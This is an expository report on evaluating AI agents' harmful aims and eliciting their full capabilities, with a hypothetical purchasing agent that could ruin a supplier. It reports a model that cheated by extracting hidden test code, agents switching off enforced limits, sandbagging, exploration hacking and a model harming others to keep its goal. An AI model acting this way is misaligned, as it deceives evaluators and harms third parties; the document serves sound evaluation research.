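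Most of these differences make the harmless task easier than the harm test, so a failure on the harmless task is more trustworthy than a success. An agent that can't find the second route when asked to for a good reason probably couldn't have found it in the harm test either, though better prompts, tools or training may raise a low score. If an agent does well on the harmless task but never reroutes in the harm test, it becomes more likely that the agent didn't reroute because it lacks the aim. Before concluding this, the tester should look for a difference between the tasks that could explain the gap.

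### Measuring how much of its skill an agent uses

The goal-directedness score that Everitt and colleagues gave their block-building models puts a number on the gap between what an agent did and what it could have done. As a formula, it is

GD = (actual − random) / (best achievable − random).

"Actual" is the agent's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "best achievable" is the average result of an agent that uses the same skills fully. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated its skills.

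Getting the "best achievable" figure is the difficult part. In the block-building experiments, blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. A single reading of an 8 cm block is therefore typically off by about 0.8 cm, which is also about the average height difference between neighbours when five blocks are ranked by height. Averaging four readings reduces the typical error to about 0.4 cm.

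One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that looked tallest to it. The average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations was the best result that model could achieve. Picking two blocks at random gave the baseline.

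They used the same approach for three other tasks. In one, they gave the model the blocks' heights and asked it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

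Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower anyway. The greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. There was a similar gap in building. Two GPT-4 models could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

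Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Those scores are now out of date, but the method is still useful for judging a null or near-null result.

Suppose the purchasing agent pays late in 3% of runs of the harm test, and an agent acting at random would never do so in a way that hurts the firm. The baseline is then 0. Suppose also that the tester has measured the parts of the second route separately. The agent opens the payment schedule when it needs to 75% of the time, sees how payment dates affect a firm's cash 50% of the time, and enters a valid set of new dates 80% of the time. If the three are independent, its skills would allow it to reroute in 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 30% of runs, and

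GD = (0.03 − 0) / (0.30 − 0) = 0.1.

The agent rerouted a tenth as often as it could have. An agent with a strong and steady aim of ruining the firm should have rerouted more often.

Now suppose that the agent sees how payment dates affect cash only 5% of the time, and nothing else changes. Its skills would then allow rerouting in 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 3% of runs, and

GD = (0.03 − 0) / (0.03 − 0) = 1.

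This agent took the second route as often as it could. The harm test gave 3% for both agents, so the tester needed a separate measurement of skill to tell them apart.

If the agent has some ability to reroute but never does, the numerator is 0 and so is the score. If it has no ability to reroute, the denominator is also 0 and the score is undefined. This is the correct result, because such a test can't provide any evidence about the aim.

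### Where the score can mislead

The formula assumes that the agent can work out how the parts of the task fit together. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if it can't, poor planning can be mistaken for a lack of motivation. They read the logs and found that their models nearly always identified the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before stacking them. Even so, the researchers had to add a nudge in three of the four tasks, because some models didn't take into account that their first arrangement might not be the best.

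This is a much bigger problem for a rerouting test, because seeing how the parts fit together is most of the skill. An agent may know that firms need cash and that it controls the payment dates, but never connect the two. In the example above, suppose the agent has all three parts of the skill but combines them into a plan only one time in ten, even on the harmless task. Its true ceiling is then 3% instead of 30%, and its true score is 1 instead of 0.1. The tester would have mistaken a determined agent that plans poorly for one that hardly cared.

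It is therefore safer to measure the "best achievable" figure on the whole matched task than to calculate it by multiplying the rates for the task's parts. Measuring the parts separately still helps show which one is weak.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that a model uses more of its skill on a small task than on a large one. If an agent is also careless with the small tasks that make up the large one, the tester will underestimate its skill, and the score will be too high. A matched task has the same weakness, since an agent may put little effort into a task about a supplier's tax affairs. The researchers also left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. Such runs were rare for the better models, but in a rerouting test the tester should report how many there were, because an agent that wanders until it runs out of steps may lack the skill being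 tested.

The most serious limit here is that the experiments measured only goals stated in the prompt. Models also have tendencies from their training, and Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish promptly, which would work against careful measuring. No one stated the goal of ruining a supplier, so a tester who puts rerouting rates into the formula is measuring how fully the agent pursued a goal it may not have had. A low score could mean the agent had a weak aim or none, and a high score is ambiguous too, because the agent could have paid late to save money.

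### Can anyone measure goal-directedness at all?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They direct most of their criticism at the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which is defined by how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on it wanting the cheese gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50, while a coin toss gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. A tester using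 this measure on the purchasing agent would need to check whether the agent was working towards the firm's ruin or away from it, because an agent that carefully protected the firm could score as high as one that set out to ruin it.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider the mouse example with the cheese removed. The mouse can no longer affect whether it gets cheese, so all ways of moving are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as doing its best. They conclude that, on this measure, any agent is directed at anything outside its influence. If that were right, an agent with no way to harm the firm would count as trying to harm it.

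MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent's score is 0 for any goal it can't affect. Without cheese, assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss, so the score is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour can get in that situation, so all behaviours are equally directed at the missing cheese.

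The best reply is that the score measures evidence, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as evidence that an agent is acting toward a goal rather than purely at random. A score of 0 then means that the mouse's movements provide no evidence about whether it wants cheese, which is unsurprisingly true of all its movements. The critics acknowledge that the method of Everitt and colleagues, which measures capability first, could handle cases like this.

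Their example points to a check that testers should make. Before running the purchasing agent, the tester can replay the scenario with two scripts, one that pays every invoice on time and one that pays them all late. The firm should survive under the first and fail under the second. If the result is the same under both, the agent's payments don't affect the outcome, and its failure to pay late is not evidence about its goals.

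Rajcic and Søgaard raise another objection that is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and measuring its skill won't answer that. Similarly, the purchasing agent might want to ruin this firm, get rid of small suppliers in general, or buy some cheap machines. But a tester doesn't need to describe the goal completely, only to separate the aims that would lead to different decisions about the agent. For the manufacturer, the main division is between wanting the firm gone and wanting to save money. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if their users are open about the assumptions.

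### Tests that need less planning

When an agent does badly on the matched task, the tester can improve the agent's performance or choose an easier test. The most direct way to make the test easier is to show the agent the second route. For example, the accounts department could tell the agent that it may pay each invoice on day 10 or day 60 and ask it to choose, so that it no longer has to discover that payment dates matter.

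The choice is more informative if the tester varies the facts around it. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a test that does this. A model must pick one of six actions, including two options, a veto and a deferral. The researchers decide the expected action beforehand and keep it out of the prompt. They check that the model's choice changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes. This is similar to the check for whether a model is trying to add.

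In the purchasing case, the tester would first set the terms so that paying on day 60 saves nothing, then check whether the agent's choice depends on the firm's ability to survive the wait. If the agent picks day 60 only when the delay would put the firm out of business, it is behaving as if it wants that outcome. If it picks day 10 in those cases, it is protecting the firm. If the firm's finances make no difference, the agent may not care about them or may not have understood them, and testing it on a harmless version of the same menu can help to tell which.

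Showing the agent the route can also encourage the agent to take it. In the mailbox study described earlier, the model did the most harm when it read a note saying that the harmful action was the only way to save its goal. The options should therefore be described in equally neutral terms. The agent should also make its choice through the real payment tool, since the response format affected that model's choices too. An agent that takes a route when shown it might never have looked for one. It is still useful for the manufacturer to know that the agent would take the route, because a more able agent with the same leanings would not need to be shown it.

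The tester can demand even less of the agent by reopening the first route. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height, and watched whether they started again or gave up. Similarly, the tester could lift the minimum order after a month and see whether the agent goes back to cutting. That would show persistence, but an agent pursuing savings would do the same.

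The tester can separate the two aims by securing one of the outcomes in advance and checking whether the agent stops working towards it. This test applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, which they used on GPT-4 in a medical example. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to medical help.

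In this test, the agent only has to notice that an action has become pointless and drop it, not find anything new. In the purchasing case, the tester lets the agent go on cutting orders but tells it that the firm's owner will close the business next month regardless, and that another supplier will take over the contract on the same terms. An agent that was cutting orders to ruin the firm no longer has a reason to continue, while one that was cutting them to save money has as much reason as before.

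An agent that carries on may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Ward and colleagues say that a tester should in principle check every combination of outcomes that could have been the reason, but that this is infeasible in practice. With only two suspected reasons, it is manageable. The tester can also secure the savings, by telling the agent that it has met its target for the year and that further savings have no value, and then secure both outcomes together.

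| What the agent learns | Wants savings | Wants the ruin | Wants both, and either is enough | Cuts orders from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm will close anyway | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The savings target is met | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Both | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues |

The table assumes that the agent takes in the news and that the news changes nothing else. GPT-4 refused to translate the bomb-making instructions once the user mentioned what they were for, which shows how easily an added sentence can do more than make an outcome certain. Here, news that a firm is closing might make the agent more considerate towards the firm's staff, and it would stop cutting orders for that reason. A useful control is to give the agent equally sad news that leaves the firm's future open.

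The last column comes from animal research, which has used tests like these for more than forty years. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less.

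According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), moderately trained rats usually press less for food they no longer want, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing because the action has become a habit.

A tester can devalue an outcome, which makes it worthless, or secure it, which makes the agent's action unnecessary. Animal researchers also have a counterpart to the second test, in which they change how much the reward depends on the action. Either test can be used on the purchasing agent. If the tester suspects that it wants the firm bankrupt so that it can buy the machines cheaply, the tester can announce that someone else has already bought them. If the agent had been posting damaging ratings and now stops, it was probably after the machines.

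The rats also show why carrying on is weaker evidence than stopping. A well-trained rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food is devalued is acting from habit, though it once pressed to get the food. Language models have something like habits too. Everitt and colleagues found that the weaker models sometimes got stuck in loops when a task required the same output repeatedly. After months of small orders, the purchasing agent may place another mainly because its record is full of them. The tester can reduce this risk by testing a copy of the agent with a short order history, in which the cuts have only just begun.

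## Raising performance with prompts, tools and computing budget

Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds in 6 of 40 runs of the tax task, in which it has to keep the small firm's receipts under a yearly limit. That 15% may be the best this agent can do, or it may be the result of a vague prompt or a tool that cuts off long messages. The same fault would keep the agent from rerouting in the harm test even if it tried. The tester has to find out how much of the failure comes from the set-up before concluding anything about the agent.

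### What to change, starting with the cheapest

Rewriting the instructions takes little effort, so it comes first. An agent that misunderstands its role often makes a good plan and hands it to someone else, or asks for approval and waits for an answer that nobody will send. In the trajectory, the purchasing agent drafts a memo advising the accounts department to pay two invoices in January, then ends the run. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, lists both behaviors in its March 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation. Telling the agent that it may act on its own, and that nobody will reply during the run, will often fix them. The instructions should also supply general facts that the agent lacks. METR's examples include the current date, which the purchasing agent needs to tell which payments fall after the year-end.

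Worked examples help an agent that has chosen an action but formats the tool call incorrectly. The sign of this is a series of nearly identical calls, each rejected with the same error. One or two complete examples of a correct call are usually enough. They should come from unrelated work, such as correcting a delivery address, because an example that reschedules an invoice would reveal the second route.

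An agent with unsuitable tools may write that it has no access to the payment schedule. Or it may open the schedule but see only the first 20 of 90 invoices because the tool cuts off long output. If it adds up a year of receipts without a tool and gets the total wrong, it needs a spreadsheet or a way to run code. More tools won't help an agent that keeps using one familiar tool when a better one is available, a habit METR also describes. The tester should instead explain the existing tools better.

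Memory problems appear later in a run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run exceeds that limit. The agent then reopens a message it read thirty steps ago or proposes something it has already tried. Giving the agent a notes file can fix this, as can compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier steps and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. But a summary can leave out something important. If the firm's tax limit appears several times in the trajectory before a summary and never afterwards, the tester has found such an omission.

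Evaluators usually measure a computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A run with too few tokens breaks off mid-step, without a closing message. If the agent ended the task itself, as it did in nearly all the undecided runs of the mailbox study, a larger budget alone is unlikely to help. But the agent may have rushed, and METR suggests having the scaffold state how many tokens are left and remind the agent to check its answer. In a companion protocol, METR recommends a budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. If the tax task would take a purchasing clerk an hour at $40, the budget would be at least $80 a run, far more than testers tend to spend on a simulated office.

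Sometimes an agent only needs another try. For example, it picks a sensible payment date that happens to be a bank holiday, the tool rejects it, and the run ends because the scaffold treats the first answer as final. Allowing more submissions fixes this, but how much they help depends on what the agent can learn between attempts.

### Sorting the failures that remain

METR's guidelines turned this kind of repair into a procedure, much of which reappears in later official guidance. The evaluator improves the set-up on a development set of tasks and measures the result on a separate test set. Each failure falls into one of three classes, and the class determines what the evaluator may do about it.

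- A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and an answer handed in unchecked with most of the budget left. The evaluator repairs all of these, including any that first appear on the test set.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult concept or lose track of what it read earlier. The evaluator tries to improve matters on the development set, then lets any such failures on the test set stand.
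- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause trouble on others. An agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens is one example. The evaluator can repair trade-offs at test time, or work on them beforehand and let the rest stand.

A bad habit should count as spurious only if an attentive person could spot and correct it without expert knowledge, and if it recurs, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard a task is has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions probably can't judge difficulty. The evaluator stops work on the development set after fixing every spurious failure and dealing with either all the major kinds of failure or, if new kinds keep appearing, the five biggest.

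Suppose the 34 failures in the tax task have three causes. In 10 runs, the message tool cut off the owner's note before the limit. In 16, the agent checked every invoice of the year one by one and ran out of tokens. In the other 8, it read everything and had plenty of tokens left, but never connected payment dates with receipts. The tester repairs the message tool and reruns the first 10, and 4 now succeed. This raises the success rate from 6 in 40 to 10 in 40, or 25%.

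A tester who mistook the cut-off note for a real failure would have kept the estimate at 15%, which is too low. The opposite mistake is to treat the last 8 failures as spurious and add a reminder to the prompt that receipts count on the day the money arrives. If all 8 runs then succeed, the rate rises to 18 in 40, or 45%. That is too high, because the reminder gives the agent the idea the task was meant to test.

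METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate or underestimate a model. METR wants to know whether a model could be dangerous, so underestimating it is the worse mistake. METR therefore lets evaluators count a run with a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it. This is risky in a rerouting test, because the more able the agent looks on the harmless task, the more its failure to reroute looks like a lack of desire. Counting all 10 cut-off runs as successes would have given a success rate of 40%, although 6 of them failed again once the tool worked. The tester should therefore repair the fault and rerun the affected runs.

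The two tests should also treat refusals differently. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious because a little more training would probably remove them. That makes sense for measuring ability, and on the tax task the tester can reasonably fix a refusal by making it clearer that the owner asked for the arrangement. In the harm test, a refusal is evidence about the agent's aim, as is stopping to ask a person before doing something doubtful, and fixing either would destroy that evidence. The tester should fix bugs in the harm test but not try to change the agent's choices.

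METR had not run a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The three classes are useful for discussing a failure, but careful people could still disagree about how to classify the failure of the agent that checked every invoice.

### How the UK AI Security Institute works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, has a checklist for its own researchers, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot and fix glaring failures. They check that the agent is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report changes that made no difference, so that colleagues don't try them again. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models about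 as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

Some of AISI's techniques use multiple copies of a model, which may, for example, criticise one another's plans before one of them acts. This could well raise the success rate on the tax task. In the harm test, however, a critic might object to a plan that the original agent would have carried out, and the test would then measure the group's behaviour instead of the original agent's. Such a set-up makes sense only if the manufacturer might deploy one.

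AISI also considers what skills and resources a particular malicious user would have, and uses elicitation experiments to judge what the model could do for that user. The manufacturer has no such user in mind, but it can similarly consider what resources it plans to give the agent. If it expects to provide a better scaffold and ten times the computing budget next year, a null result from today's set-up will soon be out of date.

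Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have since published joint advice. Their *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five for trying things out by hand, most of the rest for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% kept unseen for the final measurement. The Network considers tuning on the tasks used for the final result to be among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The advice does not cover tests of propensity, so testers have to adapt it for them.

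For a rerouting test, the main change is in the choice of tuning tasks. If changing the payment dates solves every tuning task, the tester will gradually end up with a prompt that hints at payment dates. The tuning tasks should have other second routes, such as sending goods by rail when a port closes or borrowing stock from another factory when a supplier runs out. The tax task then goes into the unseen set. If the agent does much better on the tuning tasks than on the unseen ones, the tester has probably fitted the set-up to particular tasks, which METR treats as a warning sign.

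### What larger budgets and more attempts can add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI staff. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. The researchers tested three Claude Opus models from Anthropic and three GPT-5 models from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of hard tasks.

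Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the tasks. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier steps. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a separate language model ended runs that kept repeating the same answer. In half of the runs, feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right or, for the medical tasks, how many points it had scored. In the other half, the feedback confirmed only that the system had saved the answer.

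The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The budget column compares the study's budget with the typical budget in published evaluations, using the top of the range where those budgets vary. The last two columns compare a model's first answer with its best answer after resubmitting.

| Tasks | Budget, in tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
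|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains from a larger budget and from resubmission can't be added together, because a model that resubmits also uses more of the budget. The small budget gains for the two sets of software tasks can understate how much budget matters, since published evaluations of those tasks can already allow many millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, which a tester who stopped at 1 million would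 have missed.

Averages also hide differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On a related set of short hacking exercises, all ten were still improving at 50 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report by AISI and the security company Irregular, explains that many older models had gained little from extra budget because they lost track of where they were, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Newer models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks for the first time only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The purchasing agent might therefore need a larger budget after an upgrade, even if the old budget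 was ample for the old model.

A token budget that is too small affects the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A small budget is a particular problem when testing for rerouting, which comes late in a run. The purchasing agent has to place orders, run into the minimum and deal with its other suppliers before it looks for another way to hurt the firm, so if the tokens run out, it will probably be during the rerouting that the test was designed to observe.

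More tokens don't help an agent that keeps giving essentially the same answer. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended for this reason. On TerminalBench, by contrast, over a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens. Before paying for a larger budget, a tester can count how many runs of the tax task ended in each way.

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and regard their results as a lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. Their FrontierMath figures are rough because the set had only twelve tasks. Stronger models are now available, and because newer models have tended to make better use of large budgets, the study is more likely to understate than overstate what a current agent would gain.

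### Whether an agent pursuing a harm would get feedback

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting helped nearly three times as much when the model was told whether its answers were right. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as when an agent runs code or looks for a formal proof. An agent trying to break into a server also usually gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded.

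The purchasing agent quickly learns whether it can pay late, because the payment tool accepts or rejects a date within seconds, but it learns much more slowly whether paying late is hurting the firm. The owner might send a worried message two weeks later, or borrow money and say nothing. AISI suspects that extra compute helps less when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, so for this kind of harm the gains without feedback are the better guide to how much extra compute would help.

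Even those gains may be overstated. In the runs without feedback, a problem counted as solved if the model gave the right answer at any point, even if it later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, the solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. An agent in a company can't try ten plans and have only the most effective one count. Its failed attempts also have consequences, because suppliers complain about late payments, and after the second complaint someone may check what the agent is doing.

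Another reason to leave correctness messages out of the tax task is that the harm test can't include an equivalent. The equivalent would be a message that the firm is still in business and the agent should try again, which would amount to an instruction to ruin the firm. A tax score that depends on correctness messages therefore overstates what the agent could have done in the harm test. In both tests, the agent should get the same error messages from its tools, be free to try again after an error, and receive news from the firm after the same delay.

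The tester can still run the tax task separately with messages that tell the agent whether each attempt was correct, to diagnose why it fails. If success rises from 25% to 60%, the agent can find the second route but can't tell when that route has worked. That agent would be more dangerous in a job where it can see the results of its actions immediately.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Improving the set-up can lead an agent to succeed in ways the tester didn't plan for. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its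 intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

The model and its runs were the same in every row. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the compute study, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. The problem has persisted. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are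 improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

This problem especially affects rerouting tests, because they are designed to detect an agent getting round an obstacle. Suppose that, after further improvements, the purchasing agent makes 40 new runs of the tax task. In 8 it moves payments past the year-end, as the tester expected. In 14 it finds the setting that enforces the minimum order, switches it off and goes on cutting orders. In the other 18 it makes no progress. The success rate is 20% (8 of 40) if switching off the minimum counts as failure, 55% (22 of 40) if it counts as success, and 31% (8 of 26) if those 14 runs are left out.

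The 55% figure is the best of these for judging whether the agent could have found another way to ruin the firm, provided that the agent can reach the same setting in the harm test. An agent that meant to ruin the firm would have no reason to respect the minimum order. If the agent could reach the setting only because of a mistake in the simulation, the tester should lock it in both tests and rerun them. Either way, the tester has to choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it to both tests. A tester who counts the trick as ability on the tax task but dismisses it as a glitch in the harm test will conclude that the agent can find other routes but never does, whatever the agent's goals.

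METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A prompt that raises the success rate may therefore have made the agent less careful about rules, and the tester should check whether the agent is succeeding more often legitimately or by cheating.

### Carrying the settings over to the harm test

Once the tester has settled on a set-up, the harm test must use the same instructions, examples, tools, memory, token budget, retries and scoring rule. The same company must also run the model, because the Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Only the goal and the facts that go with it should differ. An agent's success on the tax task with 20 million tokens and a notes file doesn't show what it could have done in a harm test with 2 million tokens and no notes.

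A tester who sees no harm at first and keeps adjusting the prompt during the harm test will eventually get a run that looks harmful. If each of 20 prompts has a 5% chance of producing such a run by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester hoping for a clean result can make the opposite mistake and stop improving the set-up as soon as the agent looks harmless. Tuning only on harmless tasks guards against both mistakes, and a log of every setting tried lets other people check the tuning. Tuning this way doesn't guarantee that the final prompt is neutral, which needs a separate check, because an instruction to act without asking may be innocent in the tax task but encourage harm in the harm test.

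### When to stop improving the set-up

AISI is trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets, by checking whether harder tasks are still coming within a model's reach as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on the growth that remains at the largest budget tested. If y(B) is the success rate in per cent at budget B, then

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Let g be the gain in success rate from the last doubling of the budget, converted into percentage points per tenfold increase. The remaining growth is called weak when g is below 1. If the purchasing agent succeeds in 62% of runs at 5 million tokens and 68% at 10 million, then g = 6 / log₁₀(2) ≈ 20, and the tester should raise the budget.

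The threshold is too fine for a small test. With 50 runs, a single extra success adds 2 points, which makes g about 6.6. So g is below 1 only if the last doubling brought no new successes, which can easily happen by luck. If the doubling really adds 3 points, there will still be no new success in 50 runs about 22% of the time. Requiring two doublings in a row without a new success reduces that chance to about 5%, if each really adds 3 points.

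The tester can run the agent at only the largest budget and note how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, rather than doing separate runs for each budget. This shortcut is less reliable if the scaffold shows the agent how many tokens are left, since an agent with a smaller budget might have worked differently.

AISI and Irregular also discuss choosing a budget by the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For a null result, this can lead the tester to stop too early. If runs of 5 million tokens cost $1 and succeed 20% of the time, each success costs $5. If runs of 50 million tokens cost $10 and succeed 60% of the time, each success costs about $17. The smaller budget is better value, but the agent succeeds only a third as often with it, so the result understates what the agent can do. The larger budget is still modest, since AISI's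 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

A flat curve may also come from something other than the agent, such as a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or a poor memory tool. A reasonable rule is to stop when all of the following hold on the harmless tasks:

- two successive doublings of the token budget have brought no new successes;
- few of the failed runs ended because they hit a limit;
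- the last few changes to the prompts and tools made no difference;
- the tester knows of no easy change with which, in the words of METR's protocol, another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the result.

The tester's next step depends on where the curve flattened. In AISI's simulated network attack, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos was already completing most of the attack. If the purchasing agent levels off at 70% on the tax task, the tester can go on to the harm test. If it levels off at 15%, better prompts and bigger budgets probably won't raise its score further, and the tester has to either train the model further or use a test that needs less planning.

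## Raising performance by fine-tuning

A purchasing agent that stays at 15% on the tax task, whatever prompts and budgets its testers try, may still have more skill than its score reflects. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the billions of stored numbers it uses to compute its output. A training program runs the model on small batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more likely.

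Fine-tuning can bring out skill that prompting misses, because the tester no longer has to find the right words. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention language models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which few testers would think to check for. Training on good answers can make them more likely under many wordings, including ones nobody tried.

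### Demonstrations and rewards

The simplest method is to train the model on demonstrations, which are complete records of successful runs, so that it learns to reproduce each step. A demonstration might show an agent finding the usual meeting room closed and moving the meeting to the canteen. The tester needs correct examples, written by people or another model, that the model being trained can imitate.

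The alternative is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The tester needs no demonstrations, only a reliable score and some initial success to reinforce. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts for or against the behaviour in it according to

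advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that task. With groups of eight, an agent that succeeds 15% of the time will succeed at least once in 1 − 0.85⁸ = 73% of groups. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will do so in only 0.8% of groups. Attempts also have to vary. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid high-scoring attempts and found that demonstrations quickly recovered skill that reward training had missed.

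Another advantage of demonstrations for a rerouting test is that the tester can read every step before the model learns from it. Reward training reinforces whatever scored well, so if switching off the minimum order earns a good score, the agent will learn to switch it off.

### Recovering skill that researchers had hidden

To find out how well fine-tuning brings out skill, researchers need models whose skill they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by password-locking, which meant training each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password.

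On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, no number of demonstrations brought the model up to its score with the password. Demonstrations from a weaker model also usually left a large gap. Reward training recovered most of the coding skill but did much worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

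*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recovering a model's hidden skill. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could do this in that study, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Hofstätter and colleagues also used circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing, to build a locked model that is harder to unlock.

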